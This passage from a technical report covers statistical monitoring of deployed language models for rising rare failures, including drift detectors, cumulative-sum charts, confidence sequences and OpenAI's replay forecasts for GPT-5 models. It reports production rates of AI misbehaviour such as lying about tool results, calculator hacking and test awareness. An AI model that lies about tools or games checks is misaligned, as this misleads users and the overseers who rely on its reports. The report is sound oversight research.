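MMD does no better at detecting this change. Squared MMD scales with the square of the change, so with a kernel that never exceeds 1 it can reach only about $2 \times 0.00009^2$, or 0.000000016. Between two windows of 10,000 turns, chance alone produces differences in squared MMD on the order of 0.0001, times a factor that depends on the kernel.

Much larger windows wouldn't solve the problem. With 330 million turns, ordinary changes in what people ask about would be highly statistically significant every day, so the alarm would never stop. The rise is far easier to detect with a grader that counts this one failure, because it should find one case in 100,000 turns before the rise and ten after it. The window size needed for an alarm on the failure rate has to be calculated separately.

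Published tests of drift detectors use much larger changes than the one in this example. Rabanser and colleagues altered images of digits and everyday objects, and the smallest share they altered was 10%, over a thousand times the change here. They found that a two-sample test on a trained classifier's outputs worked best. That may well hold for broad shifts in chat traffic, but it isn't evidence about rare failures.

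### Alarms without any change in harm

In the table, the holiday traffic would set off an alarm long before the failure would. A new product feature can too, because it brings in requests of a kind that the reference window doesn't contain. Rabanser and colleagues note that real distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers use measures of input drift as a proxy for lost performance, although the two are only weakly correlated.

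Reweighting old graded turns to match the new mix of inputs can replace new grading only if the same inputs still lead to the same failures. Leest and colleagues tested reweighting on a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They simulated a fall in listening and, separately, a data fault that set half of the customers' recorded activity to zero. Both made customers look less active. For the fall in listening, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) with an average error of 0.01. For the data fault, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that performance hadn't changed.

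Chat logs can have the same problem. If a logging fault removes the records of web searches, the traffic appears to have shifted towards questions that need no search. Before reweighting anything, the developer has to find out whether the traffic changed or only the records did.

### ProxyDrift at Microsoft

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system that detects drift in traffic developers aren't allowed to read. Microsoft runs it in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. A language model inside the protected environment describes each interaction on 17 dimensions, such as intent, tone and subject, and software records another four directly, including language and word count. Only these descriptions leave the environment, and scheduled jobs aggregate them daily.

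ProxyDrift compares production traffic with the test sets that developers use offline. For each dimension $i$, it calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance $d$ between the production shares $P$ and the test-set shares $O$. It then shuffles the test-set shares among the categories 50,000 times to find the average distance for a random arrangement. The alignment score is

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(P,O)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(P,\pi(O))]}\right)$$

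where $\pi$ is a random shuffle. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to production than a random arrangement. This isn't a significance test, because it measures how large the mismatch is and not whether chance could explain it.

The overall score is a weighted average of the $a_i$. Experts choose an importance $w_i$ for each dimension, and the system lowers it when the dimension repeats information from others that it has already counted:

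$$A = \frac{\sum_i \tilde w_i\,a_i}{\sum_i \tilde w_i}, \qquad \tilde w_i = w_i \max(0,\,1-0.8\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ measures the overlap. Without this discount, several near-copies of one dimension could dominate the score.

The main test used a week of requests for Excel documents in April 2026. Microsoft's existing hand-made test set scored 0.284. A synthetic set of about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.897 when the sampler drew each dimension separately, and 0.917 when it preserved relationships between dimensions. The mismatch had made the product look better than it was. A model rated the accuracy of the product's answers at an average of 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the aligned one.

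That is good evidence that a test set can be very unlike real use. The high synthetic scores are less surprising, because the samplers copied the production shares that the score measures. The evaluation also didn't test whether ProxyDrift detects a change in live traffic from one week to the next.

It would detect rare failures poorly in any case. When the researchers had a model turn descriptions into requests and then classify those requests again, it often labeled rarer emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as "neutral". If the same thing happens in production, a rare category can grow without appearing in the totals. Even if a failure had its own category and the classifier never missed it, the tenfold rise in the earlier example would lower that dimension's score only from 1 to about 0.99, assuming an average shuffled distance of 0.5, and would hardly change the overall score.

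The individual categories can be more useful than the overall score. Levit and colleagues compared them with users' ratings of answers about Excel files, and found somewhat more complaints when a question depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but engineers investigated and found that the software dropped some of this information before passing the file to the model. After a fix, they rechecked only five disliked answers for each feature, and between one and three of the five became satisfactory.

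### DriftGuard's separate alarms for harm

A detector can also focus on the part of the traffic where harm is likely. Suppose the failure that rose from 1 to 10 per 100,000 turns occurs only in 1% of the traffic. Within that 1%, the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, so a window of 10,000 such turns should contain 10 cases before the change and 100 after.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a classifier that detects toxic comments. The system measures global drift as the Jensen-Shannon distance between short character sequences in old and new comments. It has separate signals for attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity the classifier predicts, and the toxic comments it misses. Any one of them can raise the alarm.

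The researchers tested it on two shifts. In the first, they trained the classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments and applied it to 6,500 from 2017. In the second, they trained it on the Jigsaw dataset and applied it to 3,000 examples from DynaHate, a dataset built to challenge hate-speech classifiers.

| Signal | Change on Civil Comments | Change on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Global drift | 0.0775, no alarm | 0.2796, no alarm |
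| Share of identity attacks | +0.0325, alarm | not available |
| Average identity-attack score | +0.0313, alarm | not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | +0.0065, no alarm | +0.2188, alarm |
| Average predicted toxicity | −0.0007, no alarm | +0.1409, alarm |
| Share predicted toxic | −0.0011, no alarm | +0.1653, alarm |
| Share toxic but missed | +0.0123, alarm | +0.1311, alarm |

The Civil Comments result shows that harm can change while most of the overall measures stay nearly flat. But the global alarm did not go off partly because the researchers set its threshold at 0.30. A threshold of 0.05 would have set it off in both tests. An entirely new kind of comment with its own category would have to make up at least 17% of traffic to reach 0.30. Xin and colleagues describe the thresholds as operating choices and leave their calibration to future work. Calibration matters when any of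 seven signals can raise the alarm. If each had an independent 5% false alarm rate, at least one would go off in about 30% of quiet periods.

The signal for missed toxic comments also used the true labels, which a live system doesn't have right away. The paper suggests substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but doesn't test them. The harm was also common, since the published recall and miss rates imply that about half of the Civil Comments test set was toxic. Missed toxic comments rose by 1,230 per 100,000, over a hundred times the rise in the rare-failure example.

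### Claude's degraded responses in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes behaviour drift that began on the company's servers. On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer conversations, which gave worse responses. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how traffic was spread across servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

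Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other, in a compiler, could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

None of this required any change in what users asked, so a detector that used only their messages would have had little to find. Anthropic did run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the problem partly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final score could look normal. Anthropic wasn't running quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, where the routing error was. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and engineers didn't immediately connect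 the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change.

Users noticed first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. It has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously in production. The postmortem gives the share of requests affected but not how many responses were worse, so it doesn't show how far any failure rate rose.

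Sending a model the same prompt each time removes input drift from the comparison. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens (words or parts of words). A permutation test then compares the average log probabilities from two periods. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, this test gave an altered model a higher drift score than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for an MMD test on longer responses. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with \$146 for the MMD test. The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints this way for over four months.

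The method is very sensitive to a change that affects every request, but it can easily miss a routing error that affects only a few. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server independently of each other, ten probes have a 92% chance of missing the error. The test also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one, since new hardware can also alter the probabilities.

A probe also has to go through the same product as the user's request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made Claude Code worse but didn't affect the API, so probes sent straight to the API would have missed them. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction limited the length of the model's answers. Weeks of internal testing had found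 no problem with that instruction, but when the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, scores on one of them fell by 3%.

### Sampling more heavily where traffic has changed

A drift alarm can show where to look for harm, though it doesn't measure it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the old-or-new classifier most confidently calls new, to see whether the deployed model does badly on them. This check is quick, but it covers only the most extreme examples, so their failure rate isn't the failure rate for the new traffic as a whole.

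To estimate prevalence as well, the developer can treat new and growing kinds of conversation as a separate stratum. Software clusters old and new conversations together and divides each cluster's current share of traffic by its earlier share. The stratum contains the clusters that are new or have grown by more than a chosen factor. The developer draws turns at random from this stratum and from the rest of the log, and weights them as in any stratified estimate.

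Suppose a cluster of requests about a new feature has grown from 0.1% to 1% of the turns in a log of 10 million, and that this cluster accounts for the whole rise in failures from 1 to 10 per 100,000 turns. The cluster then contains about 900 of the log's 1,000 failures. Its growth is easy to detect because a window of 10,000 turns contains about 100 of its turns instead of 10.

A uniform sample of 20,000 turns should contain two failures, and the standard error of the estimated total is about 710. If the developer instead takes 5,000 of the 20,000 turns from the cluster, the sample should contain about 45 failures, and the standard error falls to about 290. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rest of the log, which is sampled more lightly.

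This helps only when the failure comes with a visible change in traffic. If the model starts failing on requests that are as common as before, no cluster grows. In that case, the developer can stratify the sample by technical records, such as the server type, model version and product release that handled each request. When the first Claude bug was affecting 0.8% of requests, a uniform sample of 5,000 would have included only about 40 affected requests. Drawing 2,500 from each type of server would have allowed a direct comparison, but only if the logs recorded which server had answered.

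## How soon can a rise in a rare failure be detected?

A developer who grades a new sample every week has to decide each time whether to raise an alarm or wait for more data. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but waiting exposes more users to the failure if its rate has risen. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

### Why weekly significance tests mislead

Suppose a developer tracks 20 failure categories, as OpenAI does, and tests each one every week at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, about 52 of the 1,040 tests in a year will give a false alarm, and at least one category will appear to have changed in 64% of weeks.

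Rare categories give somewhat fewer false alarms because failures come in whole numbers. If the developer grades 200,000 turns a week and one turn in 100,000 fails, the sample will contain two failures on average. Chance alone produces five or more in 5.3% of weeks and six or more in 1.7%, so a test at the 5% level can flag a rise only when there are at least six. Twenty such categories would still give about 17 false alarms a year.

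A stricter test takes longer to detect a real rise. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the developer would have to wait for a week with at least ten failures before raising the alarm. If the failure rate tripled, the sample would average six failures a week, and it would take 12 weeks on average for a week with at least ten to occur. Three consecutive weeks with seven, eight and nine failures would not trigger the alarm, although together they are strong evidence of a rise.

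According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), rules that use only the latest observation come from early work on industrial quality control and can be very slow to detect small changes.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart combines evidence from several weeks. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the version for rare events. If $Y_t$ is the number of failures in week $t$, the chart's value is

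$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + Y_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the normal expected count and $\lambda_1$ is the count after the rise that the developer wants to detect. For a rise from two failures a week to six, $k$ is $4/\ln 3$, or 3.64. A count above 3.64 is more likely at the higher rate, and a count below it is more likely at the lower rate.

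In this example, the rate triples at the start of the third week, and the alarm threshold is 7.

| Week | Failures | Failures minus 3.64 | Chart value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +1.36 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 7 | +3.36 | 4.72 |
| 5 | 6 | +2.36 | 7.08 |

The chart crosses the threshold in the third week after the rise. Its value never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a deficit that later failures would first have to offset.

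Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound of $e^b$ observations on the average time to a false alarm, where $b$ is the threshold in units of the log-likelihood ratio. One unit on this chart equals $\ln 3$, so a threshold of 7 gives an average of at least $3^7$, or 2,187, weeks before a false alarm. Twenty charts with the same guarantee would together give at most about one false alarm every two years on average.

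A one-week rule with a threshold of nine failures raises false alarms about as rarely as the chart, once every 4,200 weeks on average. But it takes six or seven weeks on average to detect a tripled failure rate, while the chart takes three or four.

Cumulative sums can also work on a much shorter timescale. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses them to detect when an AI agent's behaviour departs from that of healthy runs. This can catch a failure while the agent is still working, but it doesn't measure how common such failures are.

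### How delay depends on the threshold and the base rate

For a large threshold, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

where $\gamma$ is the required average time to a false alarm and $I$ is the average information from each observation after the change. Halme and Koivunen define $I$ as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the new distribution from the old one. For weekly failure counts it is

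$$I = \lambda_1 \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

In the example, $I$ is 2.59 and the delay is $7.69/2.59$, or about three weeks. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$, extra protection against false alarms adds little delay. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 triples the guaranteed interval between false alarms and adds only about three days to the delay.

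The base rate affects the delay far more. If both rates fall by a factor of ten, so does $I$, and the delay becomes ten times longer. The table shows approximate delays for a developer who grades 200,000 turns a week, tunes each chart to the size of rise it should detect, and requires an average of at least 2,187 weeks between false alarms.

| Failures per 100,000 turns before the rise | Rate doubles | Rate triples | Rate rises tenfold |
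|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 week | first week | first week |
| 1 | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | first week |
| 0.1 | 2 years | 30 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 0.01 | 19 years | 6 years | 27 weeks |

Detecting a tripled failure rate takes about 18 failures after the rise, whatever the base rate, and detecting a doubled one takes about 40. The developer can collect these failures sooner by grading more turns or by sampling more heavily where the failure occurs. Detecting a rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 takes about 55,000 graded turns, compared with hundreds of millions for a test on the whole input distribution.

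These figures assume the grader has no false positives. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the weekly count would rise from about 202 to 205 when the true rate tripled. Detecting the rise would then take over four years instead of three weeks, so the developer should confirm flagged turns before adding them to the chart.

The usual charts give equal weight to each extra week of delay, but harm can compound, for example when users share a method for getting dangerous instructions. Halme and Koivunen describe a modified chart for when the harm from delay grows by a factor of $\beta$ each period, which adds $\ln \beta$ to the log-likelihood ratio at every step. If the harm doubles each week, this is roughly the same as subtracting 3.01 from each count instead of 3.64. The chart then rises faster, so the developer needs a higher threshold to keep the same protection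 against false alarms.

### Uncertainty in the baseline

A developer usually has to estimate the normal rate from a few weeks of data. If four weeks contain eight failures, the estimate is two a week, but the 95% upper limit is 3.6. If the true rate is 3.6, a chart that subtracts 3.64 each week would give a false alarm roughly every six months, though the developer designed it to run for more than 40 years without one.

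In simulations by Heidema and colleagues, 40% to 60% of charts with estimated baselines had a shorter average time to a false alarm than intended. More baseline data helped less than expected when events were rare. With an average of 0.1 events per period, the standard deviation of the average time to a false alarm across charts was still 44% of its mean after 1,000 baseline periods.

One solution is to set the threshold as if the true baseline were at its 95% upper limit. This correction was tested on cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries, using a three-year baseline and seven years of monitoring. Uncorrected charts raised 26 alarms, of which 14 matched known outbreaks and 12 were false. Corrected charts raised 10 alarms, only one of them false, but missed five outbreaks that the uncorrected charts had detected.

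This trade may suit a small safety team that can't investigate dozens of alarms. Halme and Koivunen suggest that someone who monitors many streams may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the time between them. In the chikungunya test, that share fell from 46% to 10%.

### Confidence sequences

A cumulative-sum chart gives an alarm but doesn't estimate the current failure rate. Developers often want a dashboard that shows the rate with an interval around it, and they may check it every day. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single check, at a time fixed in advance. If someone keeps checking until the interval excludes the normal rate, it will eventually do so even if the rate hasn't changed.

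Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that is valid at all times together. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the mathematical difference is where "for every $t$" appears:

$$\text{ordinary: for every } t,\; P(\theta \in C_t) \ge 0.95$$

$$\text{sequence: } P(\text{for every } t,\; \theta \in C_t) \ge 0.95$$

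Here $\theta$ is the true rate and $C_t$ is the interval at time $t$. With a confidence sequence, the developer can check as often as they like and stop whenever the result looks alarming, and the chance that any of the intervals excludes the true rate is still at most 5%. The interval at each check is wider as a result.

A likelihood ratio can provide the same protection. Each week, the developer divides the probability of that week's count at the higher rate by its probability at the normal rate, then multiplies the results from all weeks so far. If the rate hasn't risen, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The earlier example had 21 failures in five weeks, so the product is $3^{21}e^{-20}$, or about 21.6, which is just above the alarm threshold of 20. A confidence sequence consists of all the rates that such a test has not rejected.

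Unlike the chart, this product doesn't reset. After a year with two failures a week, its logarithm would be about −94, and if the rate then tripled, the product would take about 37 weeks to reach the alarm level. Halme and Koivunen point out that any rule that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm is likely to have long delays in the worst case. A developer can restart the test every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

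### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a confidence sequence with prediction-powered inference, which uses a few trusted labels to correct many machine labels. At each step, their method estimates the deployed model's error rate, or risk. It then averages the estimates from all steps so far and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound on the average risk:

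$$L_t = \hat{\bar{R}}_t - \frac{u(V_t)}{t}, \qquad V_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\left(\hat{R}_j - \hat{\bar{R}}_{j-1}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{R}_j$ is the estimate from step $j$, and $\hat{\bar{R}}_{j-1}$ is the average before it. $V_t$ measures how much the estimates jump around, and $u$ is a function that turns this into a margin valid at every step. (The calculation first rescales the estimates to lie between 0 and 1.) The method raises an alarm when

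$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the risk before deployment and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the developer will tolerate. The chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most the sum of the error chances for the two bounds. In most of the experiments this sum was 25%, which is rather high for a production alarm.

In the main test on language models, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, answered questions from five public datasets on subjects including medicine and common sense. Each step included one question with a trusted label and 15 with only machine labels. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The average risk crossed the tolerated limit at step 280. The prediction-powered method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a baseline that used only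 the trusted labels. Machine labels therefore cut the delay after the crossing by about 12%, from about 250 steps to 220.

The gain depended on which model produced the labels. The two right-hand columns show the average step at which the alarm came, the first with a fixed reliance on machine labels and the second with a reliance adjusted from past data.

| Labelling model | Fixed reliance | Adjusted reliance |
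|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest labelling model and a fixed reliance on machine labels, the method gained almost nothing over using trusted labels alone. In an image test with inaccurate machine labels, the version that adjusted its reliance did about as well as the baseline, and the fixed version could do worse. The guarantee against false alarms still holds when machine labels are bad, but the alarm can come later. One reason for the delay is that machine labels widen the range of possible estimates, which increases the margin unless they also reduce the variance enough.

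The method would be slow for rare failures. With one trusted label per step and a failure rate of 3 per 100,000, a failure would appear among the trusted labels about once every 33,000 steps. The method also averages over the whole monitoring period, which adds delay. If the failure rate tripled after a year and the developer had set the limit at double the original rate, the average would take another year to reach the limit, even with perfect labels. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for persistent deterioration and distinguish it from methods that track the current risk.

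### Assumptions that language-model traffic breaks

The standard formulas for cumulative-sum charts assume that observations are independent and follow one fixed distribution until the change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains why these assumptions are hard to justify for a deployed language model. Users adapt their prompts to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model and the sources it searches. Someone who gets a prohibited answer may reuse the prompt and share it, so one failure makes others more likely.

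Heidema and colleagues warn that dependence between periods tends to increase false alarms, and that seasonal patterns can set off an alarm at every peak. They also couldn't tell from their travel data whether the infection rate had risen or people were travelling more. A developer can avoid this problem by grading the same number of turns each week.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring is less demanding because it allows the traffic to change in any way from one step to the next. But it requires independent draws within each step, a trusted label at every step and a fixed deployed model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes that operators keep changing their models, but existing sequential risk monitors guarantee their false alarm rate only for a fixed one. It proposes a protocol that keeps the guarantee when the model changes, provided the operator meets three conditions that an auditor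 can check afterwards.

Xie recommends modelling how the current observation depends on past ones and looking for a change in that relationship. This is sensible, but it requires a good model of normal traffic, which most developers probably don't have for failures they see twice a week.

### Week-to-week variation in OpenAI's rates

OpenAI's data suggest that failure rates can change considerably without a new model. Williams and colleagues compared how much each category's rate varied across weeks within a deployment with how much it changed between adjacent deployments. They left out GPT-5.4, whose data covered too short a period, and weeks with less than half the usual sample. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments.

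Above the 75th percentile, the order reversed, so the largest changes were more likely to come with a new model. For example, hate failures rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

It is hard to say how much of the weekly variation came from users. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during deployments, so a change that appears to come from traffic may have come from those adjustments. Some of the variation may also be chance. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 over seven weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, an average week would contain only one or two self-harm failures.

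Real weekly variation matters most for common failures. A weekly sample of 200,000 GPT-5.4 turns should contain about 645 fabricated facts, with a standard deviation from sampling of 25. An ordinary 20% change in user behaviour would move the count by 129, about five standard deviations, and set off any alarm that allowed only for sampling error. For a failure with two expected cases a week, the same 20% change would hardly be noticeable.

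A single week is therefore a poor baseline. The developer should use several weeks with the same model and system prompt, and set the threshold based on how much the counts varied. A record of every prompt or product change would show whether an apparent rise began with an update.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent traffic, and recent weeks are also a good guide to normal variation. But the developer should also keep a fixed early baseline to catch a slow rise. If the failure rate grows by 5% a week, it doubles in about 14 weeks, yet each week's rate is only about 13% above the average of the previous four.

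### Responding to a single catastrophic case

Some failures are serious enough that the developer shouldn't wait for a trend. Suppose a product handles 100 million turns a week, the developer grades a uniform sample of 200,000, and one of them shows the model deleting a company's records. Each sampled turn represents 500, so the best estimate is 500 such deletions that week, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 2,800. Even 13 deletions would justify an immediate investigation.

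A cumulative-sum chart would need many more cases to establish that the rate had risen, but the developer's first steps should be the same whether or not it had. A person should confirm that the failure is real, and engineers should save the full trace before the system overwrites it. They can then search the logs for similar cases, including in traffic outside the sampling frame. Xie lists human review, a fallback system and suspending the feature among the possible responses to an alarm.

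Heidema and colleagues describe a chart that raises an alarm at the first event if the baseline contains no events and the developer takes the normal rate to be zero, because the threshold is then also zero. They treat this as a defect, since a single infected traveller does not amount to an outbreak. But an alarm at the first event is right for a failure that can destroy a company's records, provided someone checks the case before the developer shuts anything down. A credible user complaint should trigger the same response.

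## How well does replaying old traffic predict a new model's failures?

Monitoring can reveal a failure only after users have encountered it. Developers use replay to try to estimate a new model's failure rates before release. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from OpenAI's study of its GPT-5 series. Replay was good at predicting which failures would become much more or less common, but its forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

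### The five steps of deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for a replay in which model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s traffic. To forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates, for example, they used $5.4 \to 5.2$. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws user turns uniformly from $Y$'s recent traffic and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message.
2. The candidate model $X$ writes one response to each prefix. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.
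3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any important discoveries to the list, freezes the graders, and uses each failure's share of the responses as the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on $X$'s real traffic. This shows whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

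The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments.

| Model | Dates of the traffic | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | about 700,000 |

Of the 20 failure categories, 11 cover prohibited content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine cover misalignment, such as lying about tool results, and signs that the model thinks it is being tested. The researchers forecast each category for three new releases, for a total of 60 forecasts. They made the 40 forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, after those models were already in use. They finalized only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

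### Baselines and scores

The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each failure will be as common with the new model as it was with the last one. The other baseline uses OpenAI's deliberately difficult Challenging Prompts tests. For each category $c$, the researchers fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

$$\log q_c = \alpha_c \log x_c + \beta_c$$

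$x_c$ is the share of unsafe answers in the test, and $q_c$ is the prevalence in production. They then used GPT-5.4's test result to predict its production rate. A line through three points is an unreliable basis for a forecast, and only nine of the content categories have such a test.

For most comparisons, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error of a forecast $r_1$ against an actual rate $r_2$:

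$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. The ratio would be infinite if one of the rates were zero, so the researchers first apply Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure to the count:

$$\frac{K + \tfrac12}{N + 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of failures in $N$ turns. A clean replay of 100,000 turns then gives a forecast of 0.5 per 100,000 instead of zero. This keeps the error finite but not always meaningful. If the replay has no failures in 100,000 turns and production has none in 700,000, the smoothed rates differ by a factor of seven only because the samples differ in size.

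For their main hypothesis tests, the researchers used another score, the binomial negative log-likelihood per turn:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the forecast. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising, and on average the true rate gets the best score. But it gives far more weight to common failures. When failures are rare, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of $x$ costs about

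$$\hat\theta\,(x - 1 - \ln x)$$

more than a perfect one, where $\hat\theta$ is the observed rate. Doubling the true rate costs $0.31\,\hat\theta$. The same mistake therefore counts 100 times as much for a failure with 300 cases per 100,000 turns as for one with 3. Williams and colleagues say they care most about errors by a large factor, and they chose the likelihood score because it suits statistical testing better.

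### Predicting the direction of change

Nine categories have a Challenging Prompts test, so three releases give 27 chances to predict whether a rate will rise or fall. Each replay prediction comes from comparing the new model's results on replayed traffic with the old model's.

| Actual change in production | Cases | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
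| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay's advantage comes entirely from the larger changes, which also matter most for a release decision. When the researchers included the categories without a test, replay was still correct for 84% of changes of at least 1.5 times. The test for violent wrongdoing was misleading. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers in the test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but failures in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns. Replay predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3.

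Three of the test baseline's six misses for large changes were in extremism. Every model gave 0.0% unsafe answers in that test, so it predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the tests in 7 of 10. The ties are a fair criticism of the tests, since a test that every model passes can't predict a change, but they account for much of the gap between replay and the tests.

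Before release, a developer also knows only how large a change each method predicts, not which rates will change by 1.5 times. By the published figures, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. The tests predicted a change that large in 17 cases and got the direction right in 13. This comparison is rough because test rates and production rates are on different scales, but the gap between the two methods is much smaller here than 12 against 7.

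The cases aren't independent either. They come from only three releases of closely related models, and the same nine categories recur each time.

### Predicting the rate itself

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any method that reflects which failures are common will have a high correlation, because some are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

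Leaving out calculator hacking, which replay underestimated by a factor of 21, raises the correlations to about 0.95 and 0.88. This isn't a fair test, because it drops the method's worst forecast after seeing the result, and a developer wouldn't have known which forecast to distrust.

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 turns. The last column gives replay's likelihood score minus the previous-rate baseline's, in millionths. A negative number means replay did better.

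| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4 rate | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −974 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +996 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +76 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −60 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −19 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −14 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | +1 |

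Replay's best result was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and replay predicted it to within 5%. For fabricated facts, replay predicted that the rate would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth.

Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers tested this difference with an exact sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either, so the test recalculates the average difference for every possible combination of signs, about a million for 20 categories. In 66% of combinations, the average was at least as favourable to replay as the real one (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that replay forecasts rates better than assuming no change.

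A few common failures determined this result. Replay would have won on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and lost by more than twice as much if lying about tools were excluded. The 11 content categories together contributed almost nothing because their gains and losses nearly cancelled out. We can therefore learn very little from this result about how well replay predicts rare failures.

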